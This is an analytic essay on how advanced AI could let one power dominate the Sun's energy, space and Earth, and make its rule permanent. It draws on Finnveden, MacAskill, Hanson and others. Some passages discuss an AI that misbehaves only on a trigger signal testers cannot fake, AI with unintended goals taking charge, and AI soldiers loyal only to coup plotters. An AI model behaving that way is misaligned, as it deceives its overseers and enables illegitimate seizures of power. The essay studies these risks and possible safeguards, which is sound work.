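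### Solar collectors that build more collectors

One model divides the long-run rivalry into three successive contests, for control of the Earth, the Sun's energy and the galaxy. If nobody wins one contest, the rivalry moves on to the next. The contest for the Sun's energy would be a race to build a Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors orbiting the Sun.

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes how automated machines could turn Mercury into a Dyson swarm, a group of solar collectors orbiting the sun. The machines start with a square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface. They use a tenth of the power to launch rock into space, and about half of the planet's material is suitable for collectors. The finished collectors beam power back to Mercury, which speeds up the mining. Even if turning rock into working collectors takes five years, the machines would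 use up the whole planet in 31 years, most of it in the last four.

The three-contest model assumes a similar build-up but with material from asteroids. After four years, the first mover's collectors would cover an estimated 80 times their original area. A rival starting then would have to invest 80 times the first mover's initial investment to draw level, or $40 billion if that investment was $500 million. Any large government could afford that, though manufacturing and launching so many collectors at once might be harder. After eight years at the same pace, the price would be $3.2 trillion. So a small company probably could not win the Sun if a major power noticed what it was doing within a few years.

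The head start matters more if both sides can grow equally fast and neither can catch up by spending more. If each side keeps all the solar collectors it builds, and both keep building until no sunlight is left to capture, the leader's final share depends on how much earlier it started and how fast the collectors multiply.

| Head start | Leader's share if collectors grow 80-fold in four years | Leader's share if they double every month |
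|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 52% | 67% |
| 6 months | 63% | 98.5% |
| 1 year | 75% | 99.98% |
| 4 years | 98.8% | nearly 100% |

These figures are rough, because growth in the model isn't smooth. The estimate for the fifth year is 150 times the original area, whereas steady growth would give about 240 times. But the figures still show how a country could get far more than its share of world output without attacking anyone.

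The model's author expected a complete swarm to take between 20 and 60 years, and Kokotajlo asked where those limits came from. A mining colony of a billion kilograms would need fewer than 50 doublings to reach the mass of Mercury. If it doubled every month, that would take about four years, leaving aside the problem of removing heat. He also argued that self-replicating machines would be just as useful on Earth, so every country that had them would start using them immediately, because waiting a year would be like the United States deciding not to grow for a century.

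That is a good reason to think no country would choose to wait. But a lead in AI could still leave a rival starting late, and the faster the machines multiply, the shorter the delay needed to matter. At the speed Kokotajlo suggests, a rival that got the technology six months late would end up with about 1.5% of the Sun.

The first mover might also hide its activity. It could build collectors so thin that telescopes on Earth would miss them when seen edge-on, or mine asteroids on the far side of the Sun. The model's author gives this only about a 20% chance of working, and even then only briefly. A critic pointed out that most of the necessary technology doesn't exist yet, and developing it quickly would take a research programme larger than Apollo, which would be hard to keep secret.

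Even powers that started together might not end up sharing the Sun's energy, because any of them could shade a rival's collectors by building closer to the Sun. A swarm at a tenth of the distance needs only a hundredth of the area to catch the same amount of light, though each square metre has to withstand 100 times as much. The power with the most heat-resistant design could therefore win. Shading might decide the contest without a war, but rivals would presumably treat it as an attack, so it could also cause one.

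The model's author guesses that the contest for the Earth would determine about 70% of the long-run future, the contest for the Sun about 30%, and the contest for the galaxy almost nothing. No calculation supports this split. Giving the galaxy almost no weight implies that the contest for the Sun would nearly always be decisive, but two powers that started at about the same time could each finish with a large part of the Sun.

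Davidson suspects that the Earth deserves even more weight, because an economy could grow by many orders of magnitude before it needed to leave. The energy figures lend this some support. Human energy use would have to double about 13 times to equal all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and if one of two equal economies doubled just seven more times than the other, it would be 128 times as large. A country with that lead would already be a hegemon when it went into space, and expanding there would only make its position permanent.

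### Whether one power could keep the others on Earth

The surest way to make the contest for space resources winner-takes-all would be to stop everyone else from leaving Earth. Fin Moorhouse's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (Forethought, 2025) examines whether one actor could do this by filling low orbits with debris. A rocket bound for deep space spends only about eight minutes crossing the region where most debris orbits, so at present a fatal collision would happen about once in two million launches. On pessimistic assumptions, even a runaway chain of accidental collisions would raise the cost of a successful launch by only about 28%.

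Deliberate debris could be much worse. Suppose someone releases pellets a millimetre across and any hit destroys a rocket. A rocket that would meet 10 pellets on average has about a one in 22,000 chance (e⁻¹⁰) of getting through. By Moorhouse's formula, reaching that average would take about 58,000 tonnes of pellets, and an average of 100 would take 580,000. (His text gives a tenth of these amounts because of an error in converting kilograms to tonnes.) The smaller amount would fill nearly 400 of SpaceX's Starship rockets and cost $58 billion to launch at his price of $1,000 a kilogram, which a government could afford but could hardly hide.

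Moorhouse still thinks the escaping rockets would probably win, because shielding works so well against small, fast objects. A thin outer sheet shatters the pellet, so the wall behind it has to stop only a spray of fragments. For a fragment a centimetre wide, he calculates an aluminium wall of about 0.7 cm would be enough, and rocket tanks are already about 0.5 cm thick. If shielding stopped 99% of otherwise fatal hits, an average of 100 fatal hits per launch would fall to one, and 37% of launches would succeed.

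To benefit from closing off space with debris, an actor would first need a self-sufficient base there, and would then have to hold off everyone on Earth during the launches. Moorhouse argues that an actor able to do that might as well have taken over the Earth directly. Launching the debris from the Moon would be safer for the attacker, but loose material would need three to six months of passes through the upper atmosphere to settle into low orbit, and most of it would probably be lost on the way.

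In *Could space debris block access to outer space*, Moorhouse says he now considers debris "much less of a big deal" for long-run strategy than he first thought. He suspects there are much better ways to block launches, and mentions sabotaging launch sites and shooting rockets down as they climb, from the ground or from orbit, but he did not study them. These methods look more dangerous than debris because whoever used them could keep launching its own rockets. But using them would be an open act of war against countries that might have nuclear weapons, so a leader would have to overcome the checks on its power on Earth before it could rely on them.

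### Why it is cheap to send probes to other stars

Whoever holds the Sun's energy also has the means to reach everything beyond it. Armstrong and Sandberg suppose that a machine weighing 30 grams could land on an asteroid, build copies of itself and eventually construct a new swarm. Fixed launchers powered by the swarm would accelerate it, so it would carry fuel only for braking. If v is its speed, c the speed of light and u a measure of the engine's performance, the ratio of its mass at launch to its mass on arrival is

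m₀/m₁ = exp[artanh(v/c)/u].

For a fusion rocket, u is about 0.084. At 80% of the speed of light, the ratio is about 450,000, so the probe carrying the 30-gram machine has a mass of nearly 14 tonnes at launch. Even so, six hours of the Sun's output would be enough, after losses, to send two such probes to each of the 760 million galaxies they could reach.

This helps the weaker powers as much as the leader. A country with 1% of the Sun's output could collect enough energy to send the same fleet in 25 days. The leader could not keep that country out of the galaxy just by using more energy, and would have to stop it from launching. That may be possible for a power that controls the space around the Sun and has enough lasers to hit whatever leaves. A small power would also find it harder to compete if the machines had to be heavier. With a payload of 500 tonnes, which Armstrong and Sandberg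 treat as an upper limit, the fusion fleet would need all of the Sun's output for 11,400 years, and a country with 1% of that output would need more than a million years.

Over long distances, launching first matters less than having the fastest probes. A probe travelling at 80% of the speed of light takes 1,250 years to reach a star 1,000 light-years away, and one at 99% takes 1,010. The faster probe could leave 240 years later and arrive at the same time. A lead of a few years would therefore matter little unless the leader also had engines nobody could improve on.

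### Attacking and defending a star system

Reaching a star first would matter in the long run only if the settlers could keep it. In a 2026 talk based on an analysis by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, Rob Wiblin explains why a mature civilisation might be very hard to dislodge. Millidge imagines a war between two civilisations that are 2.5 million light-years apart. Each occupies a whole galaxy and has nothing useful left to invent.

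The attacker's fastest weapon is a laser, which gives no warning because nothing travels faster than light. A galaxy's worth of lasers might deliver 10³⁵ watts to a single target, enough to blow the Earth apart in about a millisecond. But an attacker 2.5 million light-years away sees its target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. A target that changes course unpredictably during those 5 million years is probably safe.

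A projectile moving at nearly the speed of light can detect its target as it approaches and steer towards it. But the defender can see it coming and only needs to deflect it. A sideways push of one metre per second a year before impact moves the projectile about 32,000 kilometres off course, more than twice the width of the Earth. The projectile can correct its course, but only until it runs out of fuel.

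Neither weapon can capture territory. To occupy it, an attacker has to send machines that slow down on arrival, and the fuel for braking makes them enormously heavier than a projectile with the same payload. Their engines would also point towards the defender and be visible for years before they arrived. The defender can rebuild its losses using nearby factories and energy, while the attacker has to wait for light to travel back before it knows whether a strike worked.

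Much of this advantage depends on distance, and the powers in question would at first be neighbours. The table assumes that the defender sees a projectile as soon as its enemy launches it.

| Distance | Age of the attacker's information when a laser hits | Warning of a projectile at 90% of light speed | Warning at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the Sun to the Earth | 17 minutes | 55 seconds | 5 seconds |
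| Nearest star (4.2 light-years) | 8.4 years | 5.6 months | 15 days |
| 100 light-years | 200 years | 11 years | 1 year |
| 2.5 million light-years | 5 million years | 280,000 years | 25,000 years |

Two powers sharing the Sun would have almost none of the protection that galaxies have. Between neighbouring stars, Millidge expects defence to keep only a small advantage. The three-contest model favours defence more, with a guess that a defender with a Dyson swarm could manage with a fifth of the attacker's energy, or perhaps a twentieth. Even then, a power with a hundred stars could overwhelm a neighbour with one star if it could aim most of its stars' energy at the same place.

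The defender must also prepare in advance. Millidge's ideal defender dismantles its stars, stores the hydrogen as fuel, and scatters its population across billions of habitats that keep changing course. A Dyson swarm around an ordinary star is nearly the opposite, since an enemy can predict the star's position millions of years ahead. Planets are just as easy to find, and people on them are easier to kill than machines. An attacker that couldn't capture a star system might still be able to destroy it, and could use that threat to extract concessions.

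New settlements would be weaker still. The first probe might arrive only a few years before a rival's, and for perhaps its first two decades it would have neither a swarm nor a protective cloud of debris. A fight between a handful of spacecraft could easily favour whoever struck first. So the claim that first arrivals keep what they take is fairly strong for distant, long-settled systems, but weak while powers are still dividing up the galaxy. It also assumes that our current understanding of physics is right, and nobody has tested any of these weapons.

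### What the law permits

The main law is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. According to *Continuing Legal Education Written Materials*, a summary for lawyers, the treaty bars countries from claiming sovereignty over the Moon or any other celestial body by use, occupation or any other means. It also requires them to authorise and supervise what their companies do in space, and it bans nuclear weapons in orbit but not conventional ones. The Moon Agreement of 1979 proposed an international regime for lunar resources, but no major spacefaring country has ratified it.

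Countries disagree about whether a company may own what it mines. The Space Review reports no universal consensus on how to interpret the treaty's principles, and says that the United States, Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan address mining in their own laws. The Artemis Accords, an American-led set of principles, are not binding. China and Russia have declined to sign them and are building their own lunar framework.

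The Space Settlement Institute's *Who Legally Owns the Land When SpaceX Builds a City* notes that the treaty also has no provision on private property, a gap that matters more now that SpaceX has announced plans for a lunar city. But many lawyers think the ban covers private land claims, because a title to land is worth little unless a state recognises it. Companies may sign deals before this dispute is resolved, and the Lowy Institute's *The real battle for the Moon’s resources is here on Earth* warns that contracts signed before any mining starts could decide how the Moon is governed.

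The Outer Space Treaty has no rule specifically about collecting sunlight. A swarm of solar collectors in open orbit occupies no celestial body, so building one appears to be legal, even if it eventually takes most of the Sun's energy. Shading a rival's collectors would probably violate the duty to show due regard for other countries' activities. But any country can leave the treaty with a year's notice, and the treaty has no means of enforcement against a country that ignores it. The law can give rivals an early reason to object, but this is useful only while they are still strong enough to act.

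### How to divide what nobody owns

The rule for dividing space would affect long-run shares at least as much as who was ahead on Earth. If each power owns whatever it reaches first, the shares depend on speed. If solar collectors multiply 80-fold in four years, a one-year lead would give one of two otherwise equal powers three-quarters of the Sun's output and leave the other a quarter. This rule also rewards whoever devotes the largest share of its resources to expansion. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith worries that people who value things like beauty or preventing suffering could lose out to "locust-like" rivals who pursue growth and power for their own sake.

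An auction would divide space according to wealth. If the leader had 90% of the world's wealth and everyone bid the same fraction of theirs, the leader would get 90% of space. The organisers could divide the proceeds equally among all countries, but that would pay the losers once for something that kept its value for billions of years. Patient bidders would do better than impatient ones, so a government that worried mainly about the next election might sell future generations' share too cheaply. If every country or person instead received an equal claim that they could trade, the shares would at least start equal, though the same temptation to sell would remain.

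Countries could also agree on shares, which would be much easier before anyone knew who was ahead. Suppose two equal blocs each have an even chance of getting the one-year lead. Each expects to end up with either 75% or 25% of the Sun, so a guaranteed half is worth as much on average, and it avoids both the race and the risk of losing it. Once one bloc has the lead, it has no selfish reason to accept less than 75% unless its rival can threaten to stop it. In 1967, two years before the first Moon landing, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up any claim to own the Moon, when neither could be certain of getting there first.

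The opportunity to coordinate may not last long. A guest interviewed by 80,000 Hours observed that everyone still lives on or just above one planet, and that people will eventually be too widely dispersed to do so. Agreement would still be possible for a while after the first probes launched, because radio messages could overtake them. A message sent a year after a probe travelling at 80% of the speed of light would catch up with it four years later, and could carry orders to respect a new agreement. But a probe that accepts new orders might also accept forged ones from an enemy, so its builders may decide to make it ignore all new orders.

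## How a single dominant power could make its rule permanent

A power that had overcome every check described so far and dominated both the Earth and the space around the Sun might still lose its position within a generation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentrated power doesn't by itself show that anyone is permanently disempowered. Someone who predicts permanent rule must also explain why the things that ended earlier regimes would no longer end this one.

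### What brought earlier regimes down

In their essay on lock-in, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman sort the causes into four types. They think a world hegemon with loyal AI could remove or greatly weaken all four.

| Cause | Past example | What the hegemon could change |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | The Spanish and their local allies conquered the Aztec empire after about a century | No outsider is strong enough to invade |
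| Ageing and death | Deng Xiaoping moved China towards a market economy after Mao died | AI systems don't age, and medicine might stop their rulers from ageing |
| New technology | The printing press helped Protestantism to spread | The hegemon can block threatening inventions until there is little left to invent |
| Revolt | Soldiers in Petrograd joined the crowds in February 1917 | AI soldiers stay loyal and can greatly outnumber any rebels |

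Permanent rule depends mostly on loyalty. Revolts usually succeed because the army changes sides or stands aside. No regime can guarantee that its human supporters will stay loyal, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that permanent loyalty would be much easier to get from AI. If a regime's forces were loyal AI, rebels would have to defeat them outright.

It is less clear how much an end to ageing would matter. Finnveden and colleagues mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would rule only four years longer without ageing, presumably because most lose power for other reasons first. Yet the economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. Both could be right, because Sandberg measures a ruler's time in office while Caplan is describing changes in a regime's ideology.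 For example, the Soviet Communist Party stayed in power for decades after Stalin's death but killed far fewer of its citizens than it had under him.

Caplan explains this softening in a blog post, *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*. He argues that revolutions bring bloodthirsty true believers to power, while an established regime attracts cautious opportunists who are a little squeamish. If the founders never died, the opportunists would never take over. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s, or training an AI to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

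### Why it matters that there are no outsiders

Soviet officials could also compare their country with others. Caplan argues that party members lost faith in their system because people in freer societies were obviously richer and happier. In extracts from his chapter on totalitarianism, published by Econlib (2005), he argues that a totalitarian regime lasts only if its next leaders still believe in it, but that as long as free countries exist, it has to let those future leaders learn about them or fall dangerously far behind.

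The timing is consistent with this. According to PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars who study Russia and its neighbours, the Soviet economy grew faster than any other except Japan's between 1928 and 1970, and narrowed the gap with the West until the 1960s. An official in 1955 could reasonably believe that communism was winning, which was much harder to believe in 1985. But slower growth would have disappointed people even if they had known nothing about the West, so the timing doesn't show how much the comparison mattered.

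A hegemon has no richer neighbour or rival to keep up with, so it can keep its future leaders ignorant at little risk. Japan did something similar on a small scale when it almost completely suppressed guns during its isolation, and it rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. People under a hegemon could still compare their rulers with the past or with a better society they had imagined, but neither would be a military threat. Caplan concludes that the great political danger is movement towards world government, and the great technological danger is anything that helps to solve the problem of succession.

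### Storing a regime's values

Even with no enemies, a regime that wants to keep its original values for a million years has to remember what they were. Written texts preserve values poorly, because nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would have thought about a new technology. Finnveden and colleagues propose storing the values in a digital mind. This could be a copy of a human brain, or an AI that had discussed difficult cases with the founders at length and could therefore judge cases they never considered.

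MacAskill describes how a hegemon could enforce a constitution by training an AI to understand it and aim to enforce it. All police and military machines would obey the constitution, stop anyone from building machines that didn't, and refer unclear cases to this AI. The hegemon would keep copies of the AI in many places and occasionally reload the original to check the versions that had kept learning. He compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton.

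Storage wears out, but digital data can survive this because an error in one copy shows up when compared with the others. Suppose each stored bit has a 1% chance of flipping in a year, and the regime compares its copies every year and restores the majority value. If it keeps three copies, it loses the bit only when at least two of them flip:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

With three copies, the chance of an error is about one in 3,400 a year. With five it is one in 100,000, and with seven it is one in 3 million. Each extra pair of copies makes an error roughly 25 to 30 times less likely, so the risk falls exponentially while the storage needed grows only in proportion to the number of copies. With 41 copies, a mind of a million billion bits would have about two chances in ten million of losing even one bit over a billion years. Real error-correcting codes need far less space than storing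 full copies.

A machine can protect its computations in the same way, by running each step several times on separate hardware and passing on the most common answer. The number of repetitions needed per step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a computation of a trillion steps needs about twice as many as one of a million.

These calculations assume that the copies fail independently, but a meteorite would destroy every copy in the same building. The regime would spread its copies, machines and spare parts across the Earth, so that only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could destroy them all. Toby Ord puts the risk of a natural existential catastrophe at about one in 10,000 per century. If that rate stayed constant, the regime could expect about a million years before such a disaster. An AI civilisation should last even longer, since it wouldn't catch human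 diseases and could run on stored energy or nuclear power during the years of darkness after a large asteroid impact or volcanic eruption. Finnveden and colleagues consider this part of their argument solid.

### Keeping the AI loyal

They are less sure that an AI with perfectly stored values would go on acting on them. Nobody yet knows how to ensure that an advanced AI has the goals its makers intended. But a hegemon would face an easier version of this problem than a company does today, because it could ban competing AI systems, which would allow its own to be slow and expensive. Those systems would need only human-level ability, and their values would need only to be close to what the founders wanted.

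If nobody solves even this easier problem, Finnveden and colleagues expect AI systems with unintended goals to end up in charge. That outcome would rule out a permanent human regime, but not necessarily a permanent hegemon.

The AI must also keep its goals while it learns. Human values seem to be mixed up with habits, intuitions and beliefs, so new experiences can change them, and the same may be true of AI. The regime could respond by frequently resetting its AI systems to an earlier state. For important decisions, it could start fresh copies of the original, give each the evidence in a different order, and follow the majority.

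Voting works well against random drift. If each of 21 copies has an independent 10% chance of judging wrongly, the majority is wrong about once in 740,000 decisions. But voting doesn't correct an error that all the copies share. If one case in a thousand contains an argument that misleads every copy, the majority will be wrong at least once in a thousand cases, however many copies vote.

To catch shared errors, the regime could show an uninformed copy a short summary of the informed copies' current goals. If the uninformed copy is sure that these goals violate a rule it considers absolute, something has gone wrong. The regime could also test its AI systems in simulated crises, but an AI might misbehave only when it detected a signal the testers couldn't fake, such as the factors of an enormous number. The regime would then need extra supervision whenever such a signal appeared, or tools for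 interpreting the AI's internal reasoning.

As a last resort, the regime could forbid whatever thoughts caused trouble. It could halt philosophy, and even technological progress, so that its AI systems never faced a question the founders hadn't considered. This would make its values very unlikely to change. But if it halted technology before it could leave the Earth, the regime would end when the ageing Sun made the planet uninhabitable, in one or two billion years.

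Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate nearly all the internal drift it wanted to avoid. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they have no argument that rules out every possible source of drift. This seems to me the weakest step, because nobody has run an AI system for even a few decades.

### Watching everyone else

A hegemon with enough AI systems could assign one to watch each person. Finnveden and colleagues estimate that chips with about the computing power of a human brain cost $10 an hour to rent in 2022. At that price, watching eight billion people constantly would cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times world output. The price of computation has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. At those rates, the cost would fall a thousandfold, to less than 1% of today's world output, in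 12 to 39 years.

The hegemon may not need so much surveillance, because it mainly has to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, building up a rival power, or leaving for parts of space it doesn't control. MacAskill expects a post-AGI dictatorship to need little surveillance of citizens it has designed to be content. AI systems more capable than the watchers would be the hardest to watch, because the watchers might not understand what those systems were doing. The hegemon might have to ban such systems, even if they would make it richer.

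This part of the argument also seems solid to Finnveden and colleagues, but they worry about hacking. A world run from one centre might be vulnerable to a single attack that would do only local damage in a more divided world.

They are especially confident that a regime could last millions of years on Earth, because it could do so without changing at all. They think it more likely than not that a regime could last a trillion years if it never met aliens. Aliens are the main exception because they might be stronger than the hegemon when the two first met, which probably won't happen for billions of years.

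These figures concern what a hegemon could do if it wanted permanence and had uncontested power. Some other estimates are much lower because they don't assume both conditions. 80,000 Hours' *Stable totalitarianism* gives a dictator who tries to rule for ever, and has the technology to do so, a 5% chance of success, and puts the overall risk over the next century below 1%. But the 5% is low partly because the rest of the world would resist, and a hegemon has already overcome that resistance. Caplan's 5% is the chance that a totalitarian world government both appears within a thousand years and lasts at least another thousand, so it is lowered by the chance that none appears.

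### Lock-in escape velocity

A new hegemon wouldn't need all of this technology at once. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can at first guarantee themselves only ten years in power. They use those years to secure another 20, and those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity", because a government can start working towards permanent rule long before it knows how to achieve it.

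Whether the government lasts forever depends on how quickly its risk of losing power falls. Suppose each period is twice as long as the one before, and the government has a 5% chance of losing power in the first. The table compares a risk that stays at 5% per period with one that halves each period.

| Periods completed | Years in power | Chance of survival if the risk stays at 5% | Chance of survival if the risk halves |
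|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 95% | 95% |
| 5 | 310 | 77% | 91% |
| 10 | about 10,000 | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | about 10 million | 36% | 90% |
| 37 | about 1.4 trillion | 15% | 90% |

If the risk halves each period, the risks add up to only 10% (5% + 2.5% + 1.25% and so on), so the government has about a 90% chance of lasting for ever. If the risk stays at 5% per period, the chance of survival falls towards zero, but extremely slowly. The government still has a 36% chance of lasting ten million years, because each period is twice as long as the last, so the risk per year keeps halving.

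The most important assumption is therefore that each period lasts twice as long as the last. If every period lasted ten years and the risk stayed at 5%, the government would probably fall within 140 years. MacAskill's argument works only if each generation of rulers becomes much better at staying in power than the one before. This is plausible while they are still disarming rivals and replacing human soldiers with machines, but less so once they have taken every such step they can think of.

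If a regime's risk of falling halves every decade, half of the total risk comes in the first ten years and nearly all of it in the first 300. Anyone who wanted to end such a regime would have to act early, when its rulers might still be calling their powers temporary.

### Whether the regime would decay

Robin Hanson disputes the idea that immortality makes values stable. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of an earlier book by MacAskill, he points out that cities, firms and nations can outlive any of their members, yet their values often change greatly. He adds that computer software is also immortal but "consistently rots".

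In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson suggests that a world government might decay the way old software does. Programmers keep adding features and adapting software to new machines, until its parts depend on one another so much that any change becomes difficult. Eventually someone throws it away and starts again. Legal systems also become more tangled with age, and empires rise and fall. A world government might decay faster than past empires because its officials would have no foreign threat to distract them from fighting one another over the spoils.

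The reply is that an AI regime, unlike these institutions, could restore its founders to their original state and ask them what they meant. Software rots largely because the world around it changes, and a hegemon could slow or stop those changes. Hanson doubts that AI systems will keep their values separate from everything else they learn. If they don't, their values would be harder to preserve. Resetting and voting are meant to work even if he is right, but nobody has tried them on anything like this scale.

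MacAskill's evidence also shows how much the result depends on how risk changes with age. One study he cites found that a firm's yearly chance of dying doesn't seem to change as it gets older, while another found that premodern states became more fragile as they aged. If a hegemon resembled those states, and its risk started at 5% and rose by half in each of his doubling periods, its chance of lasting about 2,500 years would be only 2%.

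Decay might not end a hegemon's rule. An empire in decline usually loses territory to a neighbour or a breakaway province. If a world government decayed while its AI police still worked, it might stay in power and keep getting worse for a very long time.

Hanson also expects any power from Earth to meet competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. That is a good objection to the claim that a regime could last forever, but it would matter little to people living under the regime before then.

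### Splits within the ruling group

The people who win control of the world may disagree about who should hold it. For example, MacAskill and Hadshar fear that a chief executive could sideline the board, and generals or ministers would have similar opportunities. The danger is greatest before all the AI forces obey the same rules, because a faction that commanded some of them could start a civil war and split the hegemon into several powers.

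Copying the ruler might not help make the regime permanent. Finnveden and colleagues note that people care partly about themselves, so copies of one person could end up in conflict, each pursuing its own happiness. Copies of Stalin, for example, might each want to rule. A newly designed AI with no personal ambitions would be safer for the regime.

Once every military AI obeys a constitution and refuses unauthorised changes to it, a plotter has nobody to recruit for a coup. Until then, a coup is quite likely to change who rules and what they want, but it would often still leave a single dominant power. Splits within the ruling group are therefore a greater threat to the first rulers' values than to hegemony itself.

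### Rulers who share power or change their minds

Some rulers might not want their rule to be permanent. Finnveden and colleagues accept that almost nobody may be willing to build an institution whose goals they couldn't later change. MacAskill agrees that a dictator might give up power or have a change of mind, but thinks this is less likely than it would be in an open society. A dictator need never hear an opposing argument, and MacAskill suspects that people who seize power are unusually likely to be sadistic, narcissistic or ruthless.

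Even well-meaning rulers would have reasons to secure their position. An intelligence explosion could speed up wars and upheavals as well as inventions, so rulers might need far more stability than today's governments have just to live out their lives safely. They would also have more to lose if medicine let them live for centuries.

Holden Karnofsky argues in *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021) that an open society could close itself off in any generation, and that a government that wants to make its rule permanent might need only a few years to do it. If an open society had a 1% chance of closing itself off irreversibly each decade, it would probably do so within about 700 years.

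A society could adopt safeguards that made the 1% smaller every decade, but those safeguards would have to last too, and somebody would have to enforce them. Hanson warns that a central body strong enough to protect free debate, or to stop any one country from dominating, could itself take over and freeze values.

Goldstein and Salib (2026) are more hopeful. In *Liberalism Forever*, they think writers on lock-in pay too little attention to how liberal institutions correct themselves. Marx saw real problems in early industrial society, such as downward pressure on wages and the accumulation of capital, and predicted a crisis. Instead, markets and democratic governments produced higher wages and the welfare state, in ways that nobody could have predicted in detail.

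Their argument works best if the hegemon is a democracy. AI could then permanently protect elections and courts while leaving everything else, including policy, open to change. The argument offers much less hope under a dictatorship. One advantage Goldstein and Salib see in democracy is that it lets governments make believable promises to redistribute wealth, which makes revolution less likely. Rulers whose soldiers and workers are loyal machines don't have to fear revolution, so they lack that reason to share wealth.

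### If reflection leads everyone to the same values

Some believers in objective moral truth expect everyone who thinks about ethics for long enough to reach the same conclusions. If they are right, two hegemons that started with very different constitutions would end up behaving alike, provided that both kept thinking. Finnveden and colleagues accept that their claim would then be false for any institution that took philosophy seriously, since such an institution could not both reflect freely and keep whatever values it had started with.

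A hegemon could escape this convergence by refusing to reflect. If its founders suspected that honest inquiry would lead their AI to reject them, they would have good reason to forbid it and the means to enforce the ban. Convergence would therefore most improve regimes that were already open to such inquiry, and might leave the cruellest ones unchanged.

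## How a division of power could become permanent, and how it could break down

Most of the methods that would let a hegemon keep power forever would also work inside a single country. A government without world dominance can still train an AI to enforce its constitution, give that AI loyal police and soldiers, and reset them when they drift. But the country still has neighbours, which may invade it, outgrow it or show its citizens a better way to live.

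### How a small group could entrench itself at home

Someone other than a country's lawful rulers could lock in its regime. In *AI-enabled coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar assess the risk that a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize a state. They think this could happen even in an established democracy, and that heads of state, military officials and leaders of frontier AI projects are the most likely to try. The AI they are considering would surpass the best human experts at the skills a coup requires, such as designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers.

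A plotter today must win over many soldiers and officials and hope that none of them talks. If each person has a 5% chance of refusing and raising the alarm, a plot that needs 100 people has less than a 1% chance of staying secret, while one that needs ten has about a 60% chance. Loyal machines reduce the number of people a plotter has to ask.

Courts, elections and professional norms protect democracies partly because soldiers consider them when deciding whom to obey. An AI soldier that obeys only its operator ignores them. A government can reduce the danger by requiring several officials to approve any important military order, and by buying only AI that refuses illegal ones. It would have to adopt these safeguards before the army came to depend on AI, because afterwards the people with the most to lose from them would control the machines.

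A country could also lock in its values without a dictator. In his Forethought essay on path-dependence, MacAskill cites Max Planck's view that science advances as older scientists die and people with better ideas replace them. If moral progress works the same way, it could stop once people can choose the values of the next generation. People might also edit their own minds. A religious zealot could make their own faith unshakeable, and others might come under pressure to do the same to prove their loyalty.

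A country that had locked in its regime might later become the hegemon. MacAskill gives a liberal example, in which the United States reaches superintelligence first and builds its founders' values into AI-enforced institutions. The constitution has kept those values recognisable for more than 250 years, and they could then last far longer. John Adams wrote in 1787 that America's institutions "will not wholly wear out for thousands of years". Alternatively, the country might never dominate others but keep a share of power that nobody could take from it. Only this second outcome would leave a lasting division of power, and it is harder to achieve than it sounds.

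### Why a small difference in growth matters

Suppose two equal powers never fight, but one's annual growth rate is always a percentage point higher. It will be twice as large as the other after about 70 years and 100 times as large after about 460. If the difference is a tenth of a point, the 100-fold gap takes about 4,600 years. To stay within a factor of 100 for a million years, the two would need average growth rates within 0.0005 percentage points of each other, a much smaller difference than statisticians can measure.

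Growth has to end at some point, because an economy that grew at 1% a year for 10,000 years would become about 10⁴³ times larger. When growth ends, the ratio between the powers' economies stops changing, though they may be very unequal by then. Fixed resources have a similar effect. If every piece of land and patch of sunlight has an owner, and everyone has the same mature technology, each power's output depends on what it owns.

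Expansion into space would preserve each power's share better than compound growth does. The volume a power can reach grows roughly with the cube of time, so if its frontier moves 1% faster than its rival's, its territory stays only about 3% larger, however long both expand. This assumes they expand in different directions and neither attacks the other.

Strong defences can protect a country's independence even if its share of world output shrinks. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi gives the example of North Korea, whose economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but whose nuclear weapons and artillery within range of Seoul give it far more than a twentieth of South Korea's influence. He suggests that a nuclear-armed coalition with 5% of world output could have considerable leverage over one with 95%.

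If growth continues and defences are weak, the powers need an agreement. It could fix their borders or limit their weapons while their economies diverged, but trying to equalise their growth rates would be hopeless.

### Agreeing on a treaty that AI would enforce

*Treaty-Following AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, describes how such an agreement might work. States would use AI agents that generally follow instructions but refuse to do anything that violates a particular treaty. For example, if a general ordered AI soldiers to cross a border in violation of the treaty, they would refuse.

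The two sides first have to agree on terms. Suppose both think the stronger side has a 60% chance of winning a war in which the winner takes everything, and that the war would cost each side 10% of the total. The stronger side can then expect 50% of the total from fighting, and the weaker side 30%. Both would therefore do better under any treaty that gives the stronger side between 50% and 70%.

In practice, the sides may disagree about the odds because each keeps its best evidence secret. Assadi points out that the United States might struggle to prove that its nuclear forces would survive an attack, because the evidence could make them easier to destroy. He suggests that zero-knowledge proofs, which establish a claim without revealing the data behind it, might one day help. Cryptographers can already construct such proofs for many claims about data, but the proofs don't show that the data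 describe the forces accurately.

*Treaty-Following AI* lists restrictions that states might want, including limits on very rapid automated AI research, on cyberattacks against vital infrastructure, and on helping coups against one another's governments. A ban on helping coups could protect a dictator as well as an elected government, so it might make national lock-in more secure by removing one outside threat to it.

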